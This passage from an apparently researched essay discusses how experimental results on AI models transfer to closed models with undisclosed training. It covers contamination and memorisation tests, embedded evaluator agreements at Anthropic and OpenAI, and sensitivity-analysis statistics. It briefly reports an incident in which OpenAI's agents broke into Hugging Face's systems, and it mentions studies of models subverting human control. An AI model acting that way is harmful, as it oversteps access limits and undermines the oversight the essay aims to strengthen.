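| GPT-3.5 | 47% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama-2-70B | 30% | 9% | 76% |

For comparison, a test that gave GPT-4 the first 50 words of each passage and scored its continuation had a precision of 57 percent, while flagging passages at random would have had a precision of about 50 percent. The precision figures depend on the even split. If only a tenth of the passages were memorised, the names test would have the same error rates on GPT-4, but only about 34 percent of its flags would be correct.

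The labels are uncertain. The unseen passages came from books published in 2023, and the supposedly memorised ones from popular books. OpenAI had not disclosed whether it trained on those books, and a model could learn a character's name from reviews or fan sites without being trained on the novel.

The main problem with testing models for memorised text is that the tests miss training texts, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it. Ravichander and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered only about 1 percent of training datasets by giving models part of a sample. Developers can also suppress memorised text. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* submitted 100 articles as evidence of near-exact copying, but by May 2024 the models no longer reproduced them exactly. Ravichander and colleagues think post-training or output filters were the likely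 reason. The most precise version of their own test, run on GPT-4, found only 14 percent of those articles, with a precision of 70 percent. The models in the study are now several years old, and developers of newer ones may suppress more.

### Cutoff dates and family resemblance

A knowledge-cutoff test estimates when a developer stopped collecting data. Investigators ask the model about events or texts from successive months and look for the month after which it stops answering correctly. They need only the text interface, with web search switched off. The Qwen audit found this kind of pattern when the model completed some AIME problems from 2024 but none from 2025.

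Such a test can more easily show that training included recent material than that it did not. People continue to write about an event for years, so a corpus contains little about the months just before collection ended. Suppose a model trained on some text from September has only a 5 percent chance of correctly answering each question about September's events. If the answers are independent, it will fail every question on a 20-question test 36 percent of the time, and every question on a 60-question test about 5 percent of the time. A researcher who wants to rule out contamination needs evidence that the model did not see later text, and so has to rely on the less reliable result unless the developer states the date collection ended.

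Lineage tests check whether one model descends from another. If both sets of weights are available, investigators can compare them, because fine-tuning usually leaves weights close to their starting values, while models trained separately start from different random values. With a closed model, investigators can compare only its answers, its errors and the way it splits text into tokens. They also have to find similarities that remain after fine-tuning, whereas the change detectors in the previous section report fine-tuning as a change.

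If a test shows that a closed product descends from a fully open model such as Olmo 3, a researcher can look up the pretraining corpus. But a model trained on another model's answers may behave like it without sharing any of its weights or pretraining. Heavy post-training can also hide a real relationship, and it may alter the trait being studied.

### What an imperfect test is worth

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in, with error, for a modifier nobody can observe. Suppose that researchers have a test for U with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. It flags 80 percent of models that have U, and it correctly leaves unflagged 90 percent of models that lack it. If half of all models have U, the probability that a flagged model has it is

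(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.889.

The expected cut for a flagged model is therefore 0.889 × 20 + 0.111 × 4 = 18.2 points. An unflagged model has U with probability 0.182, so its expected cut is 6.9 points.

Without the test, the best guess is 12 points, which is off by 8 points for every model. With the test, the typical error (root mean square) falls to 5.7 points. But one in nine flagged models lacks U, and for those models the prediction of 18.2 points is off by more than 14, a larger error than any made without the test.

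The expected cuts also depend on how common U was to begin with.

| Share of models with U | Expected cut if flagged | Expected cut if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5 points | 4.4 points |
| 25% | 15.6 points | 5.1 points |
| 50% | 18.2 points | 6.9 points |
| 80% | 19.5 points | 11.5 points |

This causes trouble if researchers cannot see U in the original experiment either. In that experiment, 80 percent of the tested models had U, and researchers who sorted them with the test would find average cuts of 19.5 points for flagged models and 11.5 for unflagged ones. Only 25 percent of the regulator's models have U, so applying these figures to them would overestimate the cut by about 4 points for flagged models and 6 for unflagged ones. Researchers can correct for this only if they know the test's error rates and how common U is in both populations.

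The error rates may also differ between models. Ravichander and colleagues' names test found 75 percent of memorised passages in GPT-4 but only 30 percent in Llama-2-70B. Suppose a test for U varied in the same way, and a researcher used GPT-4's error rates to interpret a negative result from a model whose error rates matched Llama's. With a prior of one half, the researcher would put the chance of U at 23 percent and expect a cut of 7.6 points. The correct figures would be 44 percent and 11 points. Anyone who uses a proxy on a closed model transports the proxy's accuracy as well as the effect, and usually has no closed model with a known value of U on which to check that accuracy.

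### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone with access to the training records would not need a proxy. Anthropic has already given some confidential evidence to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. For a review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, the company gave METR unredacted documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Later, it answered more than two dozen of METR's questions about specific parts of a risk report.

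Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer's offices and use its internal systems, have more access than this. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them for the leading companies in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to having them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. The evaluation company Apollo Research argued that month, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), that some dangerous behaviour arises long before the final checkpoint. Its example was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Evaluators who follow a model through training could also see many of the candidate effect modifiers directly.

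The companies and evaluators soon disagreed over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company's editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence. But on 13 October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October, though one of these people said Anthropic had changed its position by 8 October.

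The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or carry them to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and what they published, while it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve whole reports, but said it routinely redacts confidential information.

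Critics were concerned about evaluators' independence because the companies choose them and control their access. A public letter with more than 200 signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in future had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. But they stood by their findings, and said that apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed.

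Knowing a filtering rule might help an evaluator determine whether a safety result applies to a model, but it might also help a competitor build a better model.

### What the first agreements allow

Anthropic announced its terms for METR two days later. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions publicly without revealing what they cover. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic thinks evaluators need to know how models were trained, but considers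 some training details too commercially sensitive to publish.

METR's first assessment under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November and examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. The evaluators say they could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. The assessment did not concern transport, but a researcher interested in effect modifiers could face the same limits. METR might be able to publish a judgement about a model but not the value that supports it.

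OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said that assessors would get some of its researchers' resources, depending on the evaluation, including checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data. These are the records that a researcher would need to look up U. The individual agreements are narrower:

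- METR will assess misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to sampled checkpoints and records from that run.
- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert human control, and OpenAI will give them relevant training data and records of training interventions.
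- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it says that it accepts no payment and cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

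Some safety researchers objected that this fell short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual assessors and chooses which staff they may question. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Transluce confirms that OpenAI must approve its embedded staff and decides on requests for more access.

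Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show how a company can limit evidence without vetoing a conclusion. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

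OpenAI has since shared the perplexity of its base models over time, according to Thezvi's *AI #197*. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average surprisal per token, so a lower value means better prediction. It could help researchers match models by their strength before post-training if all developers measure it on the same text and account for differences in how their models split that text into tokens. It would not show what data the models were trained on.

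### The least disclosure that would help

None of these agreements was designed for transport, which might require much less access than a general safety assessment. Developers could provide the necessary information in at least three ways.

| Design | What the developer reveals | Main cost | How outsiders could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers about named data | Whether the model trained on each item | A search of the training data | An evaluator repeats the search; imprint tests may expose a false "no" |
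| Confidential values for a short list of modifiers | Exact values to an evaluator, and a range or a conclusion to the public | Staff time and secure access, again for each new version | The evaluator recalculates the values from the data |
| An ablation specified by outsiders | A measured effect | Computing time, from modest to enormous | Outsiders fix the design in advance and keep the test questions secret |

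A yes-or-no answer is enough when the modifier is either present or absent. If a developer truthfully said whether its model had U, the predicted cut would narrow from a range of 4 to 20 points to a single figure. For contamination, the question might be whether any stage of training included a named set of test problems. Outsiders would have to define a match carefully, since a search for exact copies would miss reworded ones. Answering many such questions could expose a trade secret, because 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish over a million combinations of sources. A developer might therefore accept only questions about published tests and a few public datasets.

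False answers are hard to detect from outside because imprint tests miss so much. A developer could reduce its temptation to answer falsely by publishing a hash of its data index before it receives the questions. A hash is a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone edited the index, so an evaluator could later confirm that the index had stayed the same. The evaluator would still need the training logs to confirm that the developer had trained the model on those data.

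Confidential values are more useful if the modifier is a quantity. The precision required depends on how strongly the modifier changes the effect. In an earlier invented example, the fine-tune's cut grew by 4 points for every 10 percent of the training text that was synthetic. If an evaluator reported only that the synthetic share was between 10 and 20 percent, a researcher could still predict a cut of 8 to 12 points. The developer could keep secret the exact share, the subjects of the text and the model that wrote it.

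An evaluator could estimate the share of a common type of training document by sampling. If about 1 percent of the documents concern AI behaviour, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten, and the estimate would have a margin of error of roughly 0.6 percentage points. For rare types, the evaluator would have to search the whole corpus. If one document in 10,000 contains test questions, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 90 percent of the time.

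Publishing the predicted effect reveals a secret modifier if it is a single yes-or-no fact, because anyone who knows that the only possible cuts are 20 and 4 points can work out U from the prediction. A range, or a prediction that combines several modifiers, reveals less.

In an ablation, researchers usually remove or change one part of a system and measure the difference. A developer could retrain a model without the suspected data, which would show whether those data modify the effect. Retraining is expensive, though. Cost limited Tice and colleagues to one run per condition, and commercial models are usually far larger than theirs. A developer could use a smaller model instead, but would then have to work out whether the result applies to the larger one.

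The safety fine-tune could be studied with an experiment that needs fewer resources. Outsiders could supply the fine-tuning data and a test, and the developer could fine-tune one copy of the closed model, leave another unchanged, and report how often each complied. This would measure the effect in the closed model directly, so nobody would need to know p. The developer would not have to reveal anything about the corpus except what others could infer from the result. The measurement would apply only to that fine-tune and that version of the model, whereas disclosing a modifier could help transport many results.

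The developer could still distort the result by running the experiment several times and reporting only the run it preferred. To prevent this, outsiders should set the number of runs in advance and require all the results, and an embedded evaluator should watch the runs or repeat one. Several runs are necessary in any case, since identical procedures produced such different results in OLMo 2. The existing agreements suggest developers might accept conditions like these. OpenAI has promised Apollo Research the tools and computing power for independent testing, and METR can choose its own experiments within the agreed limits.

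Transporting a finding about one intervention to one closed model therefore requires disclosing only the intervention's measured effect on that model. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the fine-tune does not need the training corpus. Researchers who want to apply dozens of findings to each new model would do better with confidential values for a short list of effect modifiers, and evaluators would update those values for every version.

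### Is disclosure useless until researchers know the modifiers?

Someone might object that none of this helps unless researchers already know which facts matter. If nobody knows what divides the tested models into clusters around 20 and 4 points, a closed model's corpus won't show which cluster the model belongs to. Broad disclosure can also mislead. Suppose ten tested models split evenly between the clusters, and researchers compare the split with many unrelated yes-or-no facts, each true of any given model with probability one half. The chance that a single fact matches the split perfectly, in either direction, is 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512. The chance that at least one fact matches is about 4 percent with 20 independent facts and about 32 percent with 200.

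A short list of facts to disclose, chosen before anyone sees the results, is preferable to a large release of miscellaneous facts. Researchers already have plausible candidates for some effects, such as contamination for the effect of random rewards and text about AI for misalignment scores. They can test further candidates in fully open models before asking developers for the same information about closed ones.

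Some disclosures also help when nobody knows which factors modify an effect. One is a measurement of the effect in the closed model itself. Another is a verified statement of what did not change between versions. If a developer shows that two versions of a product have the same weights, system prompt, tools, filters and decoding rule, and differ only in the web page around them, a result obtained through the interface of one version carries over to the other, even if researchers don't know which of the unchanged parts affects it.

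Developers could also place the training records of each version with a trusted third party, which would answer approved questions after researchers had identified a modifier. If the records of the retired GPT-3.5 versions had been archived this way, researchers could still learn facts about their training that nobody thought to ask about in 2023.

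## How far off could a transported result be?

Until developers disclose more about training, researchers can use sensitivity analysis to work out how wrong a transported result might be. They assume something about the missing facts, calculate the effect in the target, and repeat the calculation under other assumptions. This can show whether a conclusion depends on a closed model having the trait U, but not whether the model has it.

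In the running example, the safety fine-tune cuts harmful compliance by 20 points in models with U and by 4 points in models without it. Because 80 percent of the tested models have U, the average cut among them is 16.8 points.

### Where the record is missing

*Sensitivity analysis for an unobserved moderator in RCT-to-target-population generalization of treatment effects* (Nguyen, Ebnesajjad and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes cases where researchers recorded the effect modifier in the trial but not in the target population from cases where they recorded it in neither. Applying results from fully open models to a closed one is an example of the first case, provided researchers have identified the modifier. Applying results from one closed model to another is an example of the second, as is applying results from models with public weights but secret training data.

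The 2016 paper illustrates the easier situation with a trial of 200 smokers who were in treatment for drug or alcohol problems. Help with quitting cut their smoking by about ten cigarettes a day on average, but by less in people with severe nicotine addiction. The researchers wanted to know the effect among similar smokers across the United States, but the national survey they used had not recorded addiction severity. Average severity in the trial was 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers assumed that the national average lay between 3 and 5. The predicted cut was 9.9 cigarettes a day at an average severity of 3 and 5.1 at an average of 5. Both confidence intervals excluded zero, so under that assumption they could conclude that the help would reduce smoking without knowing the exact national average.

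The same calculation works for the fine-tune if the tested models are fully open. If a regulator believes 10 to 40 percent of its models have U, it can expect an average cut between 5.6 points (4 + 16 × 0.1) and 10.4 points (4 + 16 × 0.4).

Even when the source study records the modifier, the estimate of how much it matters can still be poor. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* (Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with artificial data that imitate an HIV trial. The target data did not show how many patients had severe immune suppression. As the assumed share rose from 20 to 60 percent, the predicted gain in immune cells per millilitre rose from 36.2 to 39.3. When the trial was first reweighted to match the target's age, sex and race, the predictions were similar overall, but they fell slightly as the share rose, from 38.4 to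 37.5.

In 2016 the team also proposed a method for a modifier recorded in neither the trial nor the target population. The 2018 paper reports an error in that work and concludes that the team's methods do not extend to this case. If a modifier is missing from the trial, researchers can't reliably estimate how the measured traits change the effect either. They can avoid this problem by reweighting the trial to match the target on the measured traits, but they must then guess the unrecorded modifier's average in the reweighted trial. Nguyen and colleagues call that average "an obscure quantity" and consider it unsuitable for sensitivity analysis.

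### Strength times imbalance

Asiaee and colleagues propose a framework that also covers modifiers missing from both populations. They assume that the result could be transported if U were known, so that models with the same X and U respond alike in source and target. They also assume that the average outcome changes in a straight line with U:

E[Y(a) | X, U] = m_a(X) + η_a(X) × U, for a = 0 and a = 1.

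Here m_a(X) is the average outcome when U is zero, and η_a(X) is the change in the outcome for each unit of U. Because the relationship is a straight line, averaging over the models in a population amounts to putting the population's average U into the formula. Subtracting the line for a = 0 from the line for a = 1 gives the effect in each population:

source: m₁(X) − m₀(X) + β(X) × E[U | X, source]

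target: m₁(X) − m₀(X) + β(X) × E[U | X, target].

Here β(X) = η₁(X) − η₀(X) is the moderation strength. Subtracting the source effect from the target effect removes the m terms and leaves β(X) multiplied by the difference in average U. That difference is the moderator imbalance. If β is the same at every X, and Δ is the imbalance averaged over the target, then

τ* = τ_X + βΔ.

τ_X is the estimate that the transport formula gives when researchers use only the properties they have measured.

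In the running example nobody has measured anything, so τ_X is the plain average of 16.8 points. With cuts counted as positive, β is 20 − 4 = 16. For a single target model without U, Δ is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, and the true cut is

16.8 + 16 × (−0.8) = 4.

For a target model with U, Δ is 0.2 and the cut is 20. In the regulator's population, where 25 percent of models have U, Δ is −0.55 and the average cut is 8. The straight line is an extra assumption only when U is a quantity, such as the share of a corpus that is synthetic. A yes-or-no trait gives just two points, and a line can always pass through two points.

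The error is the product of β and Δ, so it is zero if either one is zero. If β is zero, U isn't an effect modifier, and leaving it undisclosed causes no error. If Δ is zero, U may change the effect greatly, but its average is the same in the source and the target. This can happen when the target is a population of models, but not when it is a single model and U is a yes-or-no trait that only some of the tested models have, because the target's value is then 0 or 1 and the source average lies in between.

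Measured properties can remove an imbalance without anyone observing U. Suppose that 90 percent of large models and 10 percent of small ones have U, in the source and the target alike. The average cut is then 18.4 points in large models and 5.6 in small ones. If seven-eighths of the tested models are large, 80 percent of them have U, as before. If three-sixteenths of the regulator's models are large, 25 percent of those have U. Adjusting for size gives

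(3/16) × 18.4 + (13/16) × 5.6 = 8 points,

which is the correct answer. Among models of equal size U is equally common in both populations, so Δ is zero.

A researcher who overlooked this and used the unadjusted imbalance of −0.55 would subtract another 8.8 points and predict that the fine-tune slightly raises compliance. To choose Δ correctly, researchers have to compare the target with the adjusted source, which requires the average that Nguyen's team thought too obscure to guess. Their objection therefore applies to anyone who must put a number on Δ, though it doesn't affect the algebra of the identity. It matters less when researchers have measured little, as is usual with closed models, because they then have little to adjust for.

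### Intervals for an unknown modifier

Researchers who know neither factor can set limits on both. If β is at most Γ in size, and the imbalance at most Λ, then

τ_X − ΓΛ ≤ τ* ≤ τ_X + ΓΛ.

The table applies this to the estimate of 16.8 points.

| Largest moderation strength (Γ) | Λ = 0.2 | Λ = 0.5 | Λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 15.2 to 18.4 | 12.8 to 20.8 | 10.4 to 23.2 |
| 16 points | 13.6 to 20.0 | 8.8 to 24.8 | 4.0 to 29.6 |
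| 25 points | 11.8 to 21.8 | 4.3 to 29.3 | −3.2 to 36.8 |

For a target without U, the correct limits are Γ = 16 and Λ = 0.8. The interval then runs from 4.0 to 29.6 and just includes the true cut of 4. A researcher could say that the fine-tune helps, but not whether it helps a little or a lot. With Γ = 25, the interval includes negative values, so the fine-tune might make the target more compliant with harmful requests. The sign becomes uncertain once ΓΛ exceeds 16.8, or at Λ = 0.8, once the moderation strength exceeds 21 points.

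The interval is wide partly because it allows U to either strengthen or weaken the fine-tune. The cut would be 29.6 points if the target lacked U, U weakened the fine-tune, and models with U showed cuts of 13.6 points. If researchers know that U strengthens the fine-tune and that 80 percent of the tested models have it, Δ can only lie between −0.8 and 0.2, and the interval narrows to between 4 and 20 points.

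Results for individual models can also rule out some values of Γ. If U changed the cut by 25 points, and 80 percent of the tested models had it, the cuts would cluster at 21.8 and −3.2 points. Someone who sees clusters at 20 and 4 can reject that combination. But a trait that all the tested models share produces no clusters, however large its effect. If the target lacks such a trait, the imbalance is 1, and the error can't be detected from how closely the tested models agree.

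Measuring the closed model through its interface may narrow the interval further. In one version of the example, models without U comply with 8 percent of harmful requests before the fine-tune. No fine-tune can cut that rate by more than 8 points, so finding it in the closed model narrows the interval from 4.0–29.6 points to 4–8 points. The fine-tune in that version halves compliance in every model, so β is zero on the ratio scale. Nguyen and colleagues extended their 2018 methods to ratios and odds ratios. Researchers should therefore check whether the effects in the tested models agree better on another scale before guessing at Γ.

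None of these intervals includes sampling error. Asiaee and colleagues allow for it by extending the ordinary confidence interval by ΓΛ at each end. If sampling error alone gave an interval from 13.8 to 19.8 points, the combined interval with Γ = 16 and Λ = 0.8 would run from 1.0 to 32.6.

### A version without units

The value of Γ depends on the unit in which someone measures U, and a mixture of many training choices has no natural unit. Asiaee and colleagues therefore also express the error through two proportions, each between 0 and 1. R²_τ is the share of the variation in effects that U explains, and R²_S is the share of the variation in membership (whether a model belongs to the source or the target) that U explains. Both are partial, meaning that they concern the variation left after adjusting for X. If the imbalance is the same at every X, the bound is

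|τ* − τ_X| ≤ σ × √( R²_τ × R²_S / (V × (1 − R²_X)) ).

σ is the standard deviation of the effects after adjusting for X. V is the variance of membership, which is 0.25 if the source and target contribute equal numbers of models. R²_X is the share of the variation in membership that the measured properties explain.

For the regulator, suppose there are as many tested models as target models and nobody has measured anything else. Across both groups, the cuts have a standard deviation of about 8.0. U explains all of that variation and about 30 percent of the variation in group membership. The bound is 8.0 × √(1 × 0.303 / 0.25), or about 8.8 points, which equals the difference between the estimate of 16.8 and the true average of 8.

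For medical trials, Asiaee and colleagues suggest varying σ over a plausible range or calculating an upper limit from the spread of outcomes. Researchers who can copy the tested models can measure each one's effect instead. But σ also covers the effects in the target models, which are unknown. The effects in the tested models alone have a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Using that figure would give a bound of about 7.0, which is smaller than the actual error.

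### Robustness values

Instead of guessing how strong a hidden modifier is, researchers can calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Asiaee and colleagues call this the robustness value. For an error of size B, it is the smallest product R²_τ × R²_S that could produce the error:

RV = V × (1 − R²_X) × (B / σ)².

Suppose the regulator will rely on the fine-tune only if the average cut is at least 10 points. That decision would be wrong if the estimate of 16.8 were too high by more than 6.8, which gives a robustness value of 0.25 × (6.8 / 8.0)², or about 0.18. The product for U is 0.30, so U is strong enough to overturn the decision, and it does, because the true average cut is 8 points. To reverse the sign, the error would have to reach 16.8 points, which gives a robustness value of 1.1. Since the product of two proportions can't exceed 1, no hidden trait could reverse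 the average effect if σ is 8.0.

### Benchmarking against measured properties

A value of 0.18 means little without a benchmark. Asiaee and colleagues get one by treating a measured property as though it were hidden. They calculate how much the property adds to explaining membership and how much it adds to explaining the effects, multiply the two shares, and compare the product with the robustness value. In their illustration, the robustness value for reversing the sign is 0.04, and age, the strongest measured modifier, has a product of 0.02. They conclude that a hidden modifier would have to be twice as strong as age to reverse the sign.

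The result is less safe than this suggests, because the error grows with the square root of the product. A hidden modifier exactly as strong as age could produce about 71 percent of the error needed to reverse the sign, so an estimated benefit of 10 points could really be about 3. Researchers who report a robustness value should therefore also report the error that a modifier as strong as the benchmark would cause.

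### Simulated tests

Asiaee and colleagues tested their intervals on simulated data with a known true effect. One simulation had 2,000 people in the trial and 5,000 in the target, with a hidden modifier that raised the effect from 1 to 1.125. With Λ set to the true imbalance, the interval never contained the true effect when Γ was below the true moderation strength, and always did once Γ reached it. This confirms the algebra, but also shows that whether the interval contained the true effect in this simulation depended entirely on the choice of Γ.

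When the team added sampling error, the interval contained the true effect every time, even with Γ set to zero. An ordinary confidence interval would have contained it just as often, so this result is no evidence that the sensitivity analysis helped.

In another simulation, the outcome did not follow a straight line and the moderation strength varied with a measured property. The interval contained the true effect less than 95 percent of the time, even with Γ set to 1. This result does not support the description in the paper's abstract of the bounds as conservative when the model is wrong. A further simulation with 50 measured variables showed that the bounds do not correct for errors in how researchers adjusted for those variables. The method is therefore most trustworthy when U is a yes-or-no trait and researchers have adjusted for few other variables, although they must still choose Γ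 and Λ well.

### What other methods ask researchers to assume

Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, replace strength and imbalance with a single judgement about their combined result. Their bias function u(a) is the average outcome in the source minus the average outcome in the target, among units that match on the measured properties and receive treatment a. The difference δ = u(1) − u(0) is then the amount by which the source effect exceeds the target effect, so

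τ* = τ_X − δ.

For the target without U, δ is 12.8 points. Researchers can use δ without naming the hidden modifier or describing its distribution. Dahabreh and colleagues consider this an advantage when many unknown factors are involved, and they suggest choosing δ based on how much effects vary between subgroups and between similar studies.

Their example uses two centres from a hepatitis C trial, and they treated one as a target with unknown results. They let δ range from −60 to 60 thousand platelets per millilitre, based on how widely average results varied among the trial's ten centres. The sign of the estimated effect changed only when δ fell below about −25 or −30. A researcher could choose a range for the fine-tune in the same way. The cuts in the tested models differ by 16 points, so δ could range from −16 to 16, which gives a predicted cut of 0.8 to 32.8 points.

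δ has a direct interpretation as a difference between two effects, in the units of the outcome, although Asiaee and colleagues object that bias functions lack one. However, a researcher with evidence about strength but not imbalance has no obvious way to use it. The method has an unusual advantage for closed models because u(0) concerns the outcome without the intervention, which researchers can often measure through the interface, leaving only u(1) to guess. Dahabreh and colleagues caution that their method works best for outcomes with no upper or lower limit, and a compliance rate has both.

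Nie, Imbens and Wager (2021), in *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations*, use a marginal sensitivity model, which limits how much more or less common any value of the hidden modifier can be in the target. If K is the limit (they call it Γ), then among units with the same X

1/K ≤ P(U | X, target) / P(U | X, source) ≤ K.

A computer then reweights the source data in every way that K permits and reports the smallest and largest effects. In a simplified version that weights each tested model's cut, with the weights averaging 1, K = 2 gives an interval of 13.6 to 18.4 points. The interval includes the regulator's true average of 8 only if K is at least 3.75, because models without U make up 20 percent of the source and 75 percent of the target. This version doesn't require a guess at β, and its interval never extends beyond the range of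 cuts observed in the tested models.

Nie and colleagues narrow the interval by rejecting weights that don't match the target's measured properties. For example, if the target has the same ages as the source, they reject weights that exaggerate the number of young people. They tested this on welfare-to-work experiments in Los Angeles and Riverside, predicting each county's result from the other's. The constraint made the intervals noticeably shorter, and the intervals contained the actual results once the researchers allowed a large enough hidden difference. They leave choosing K to experts in the subject and benchmarking it to future work.

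In 2024, Huang published a two-parameter method for estimates made by reweighting the source. Asiaee and colleagues consider it the closest method to their own. It also provides a formula for the bounds and a way to benchmark them, but it does not explicitly separate moderation strength from moderator imbalance.

| Method | What the researcher must judge | Difficulty with a single closed model |
|---|---|---|
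| Strength times imbalance | The largest β and the largest Δ | Λ must allow for a target at either extreme |
| Partial R² | Two shares of variation, and σ | The shares depend on how many models were tested |
| Bias functions | The total difference between source and target, with and without the treatment | One number must stand for everything hidden |
| Marginal sensitivity model | How much more or less common any value of U can be in the target | No finite K is large enough |
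| Huang's method | Two parameters for a reweighted estimate | Few tested models may resemble the target |

Strength times imbalance is the most useful of these when researchers understand the modifier, because they can estimate its strength, β, from experiments on open models. If they know only that the tested models disagree, a bias function is more honest, since using it doesn't imply that they know why.

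### Many choices in one hidden factor

All these methods come from medicine and economics, where a study may have thousands of participants and dozens of measured traits. An AI study might have ten models that differ in hundreds of undisclosed ways. Researchers can treat these differences as one composite U, as Nguyen's team did in 2016, and measure it in standard deviations, but nobody can look up its value or run an experiment that changes it by one unit.

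If the traits are kept separate and their contributions add up, the error is the sum of βΔ over all of them, so the bounds add up too. A single trait with Γ = 8 and Λ = 0.5 gives an interval of 12.8 to 20.8 points. Five such traits give −3.2 to 36.8. This is pessimistic, because the error reaches either end only if all five push in the same direction, and some would probably cancel out. But if the traits interact, even the sum may be too small. For example, contamination might matter only in models whose post-training rewarded answers to similar questions.

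Controlled experiments on open models are the best source of values for Γ. In the OLMo 2 comparison, the 95 percent intervals for the difference between the two checkpoints' gains reached 19 points, so a cautious researcher would set Γ at 19 for a change of that kind. The experiment can't be used to set Λ, because nobody outside the company that made a closed model knows how many such changes separate it from OLMo 2.

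### Too few properties to benchmark against

Benchmarking assumes that hidden modifiers are not much stronger than measured ones. This assumption is easier to defend when researchers have measured the obvious candidates. For closed models, they often don't know even the number of weights and must rely on release dates, prices, test scores and the baseline outcome. If none of these changes the effect much, the benchmark will be low and the result will look robust, even though the training corpus could still matter a great deal. Experiments on many models would be needed to show whether measured differences between models are any guide to hidden ones.

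The benchmarks are also unreliable when there are few models. Among ten models, a property unrelated to the effect will still explain about 11 percent of the effect's variation on average, by chance. A weak modifier can therefore look strong, especially if a researcher picks the strongest-looking of several properties as the benchmark.

### A single target at the extreme

A population of target models usually includes some with U and some without, which keeps its average effect away from the extremes. A single model can be at an extreme, so Λ has to be large enough for the worst case. In the running example, a limit of Λ = 0.55 would be enough for the regulator but would give a hospital an interval of 8.0 to 25.6 points. If the hospital's model lacks U, that interval misses the true cut of 4 points.

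The marginal sensitivity model fails when the target is a single model that either has U or lacks it. If the target lacks U, the share of models with U falls from 80 percent in the source to zero in the target. The ratio of the target share to the source share is then zero, but every finite K requires it to be above zero. Choosing a finite K therefore assumes that the target is a mixture of models with and without U.

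Partial R² values can also mislead because they depend on how many models were tested. Suppose researchers test ten models, eight of which have U, and apply the result to one model without it. U explains about 27 percent of the variation in membership. If they test 100 models, 80 of which have U, it explains only about 4 percent. The robustness value for reversing the sign also falls, from about 0.46 to 0.07, so the larger study would appear less robust even though the target and the 12.8-point error are the same. Researchers with a single target should report the interval in points.

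### Training methods that no tested model used

Transport also requires overlap between the source and target populations. Nguyen and colleagues note that researchers can check this overlap for modifiers measured in both populations, but not for hidden ones. In the HIV example, the trial included people aged 16 to 75, while the target population ranged from 13 to 80. The researchers had to assume that age did not change the effect outside the trial's range.

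New training methods can put a closed model well outside the tested range. In an earlier invented example, the fine-tune's cut was 4 points, plus 4 more for every 10 percent of the training text that was synthetic. Suppose researchers found this pattern in models with synthetic shares of up to 20 percent, where the cut reached 12 points. Extending the straight line to a model with a 60 percent share gives a cut of 28 points. The true relationship might instead level off at 12 or turn downward, and researchers couldn't tell which from the tested models. If a developer has used a method that no tested model used, there is no line to extend, and the tested models provide no evidence for any value of Γ.

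Nguyen and colleagues suggest narrowing the target population to the part the trial covered. For a single closed model outside the tested range, that would mean not transporting the result.

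## Can testing many models replace knowledge of their training?

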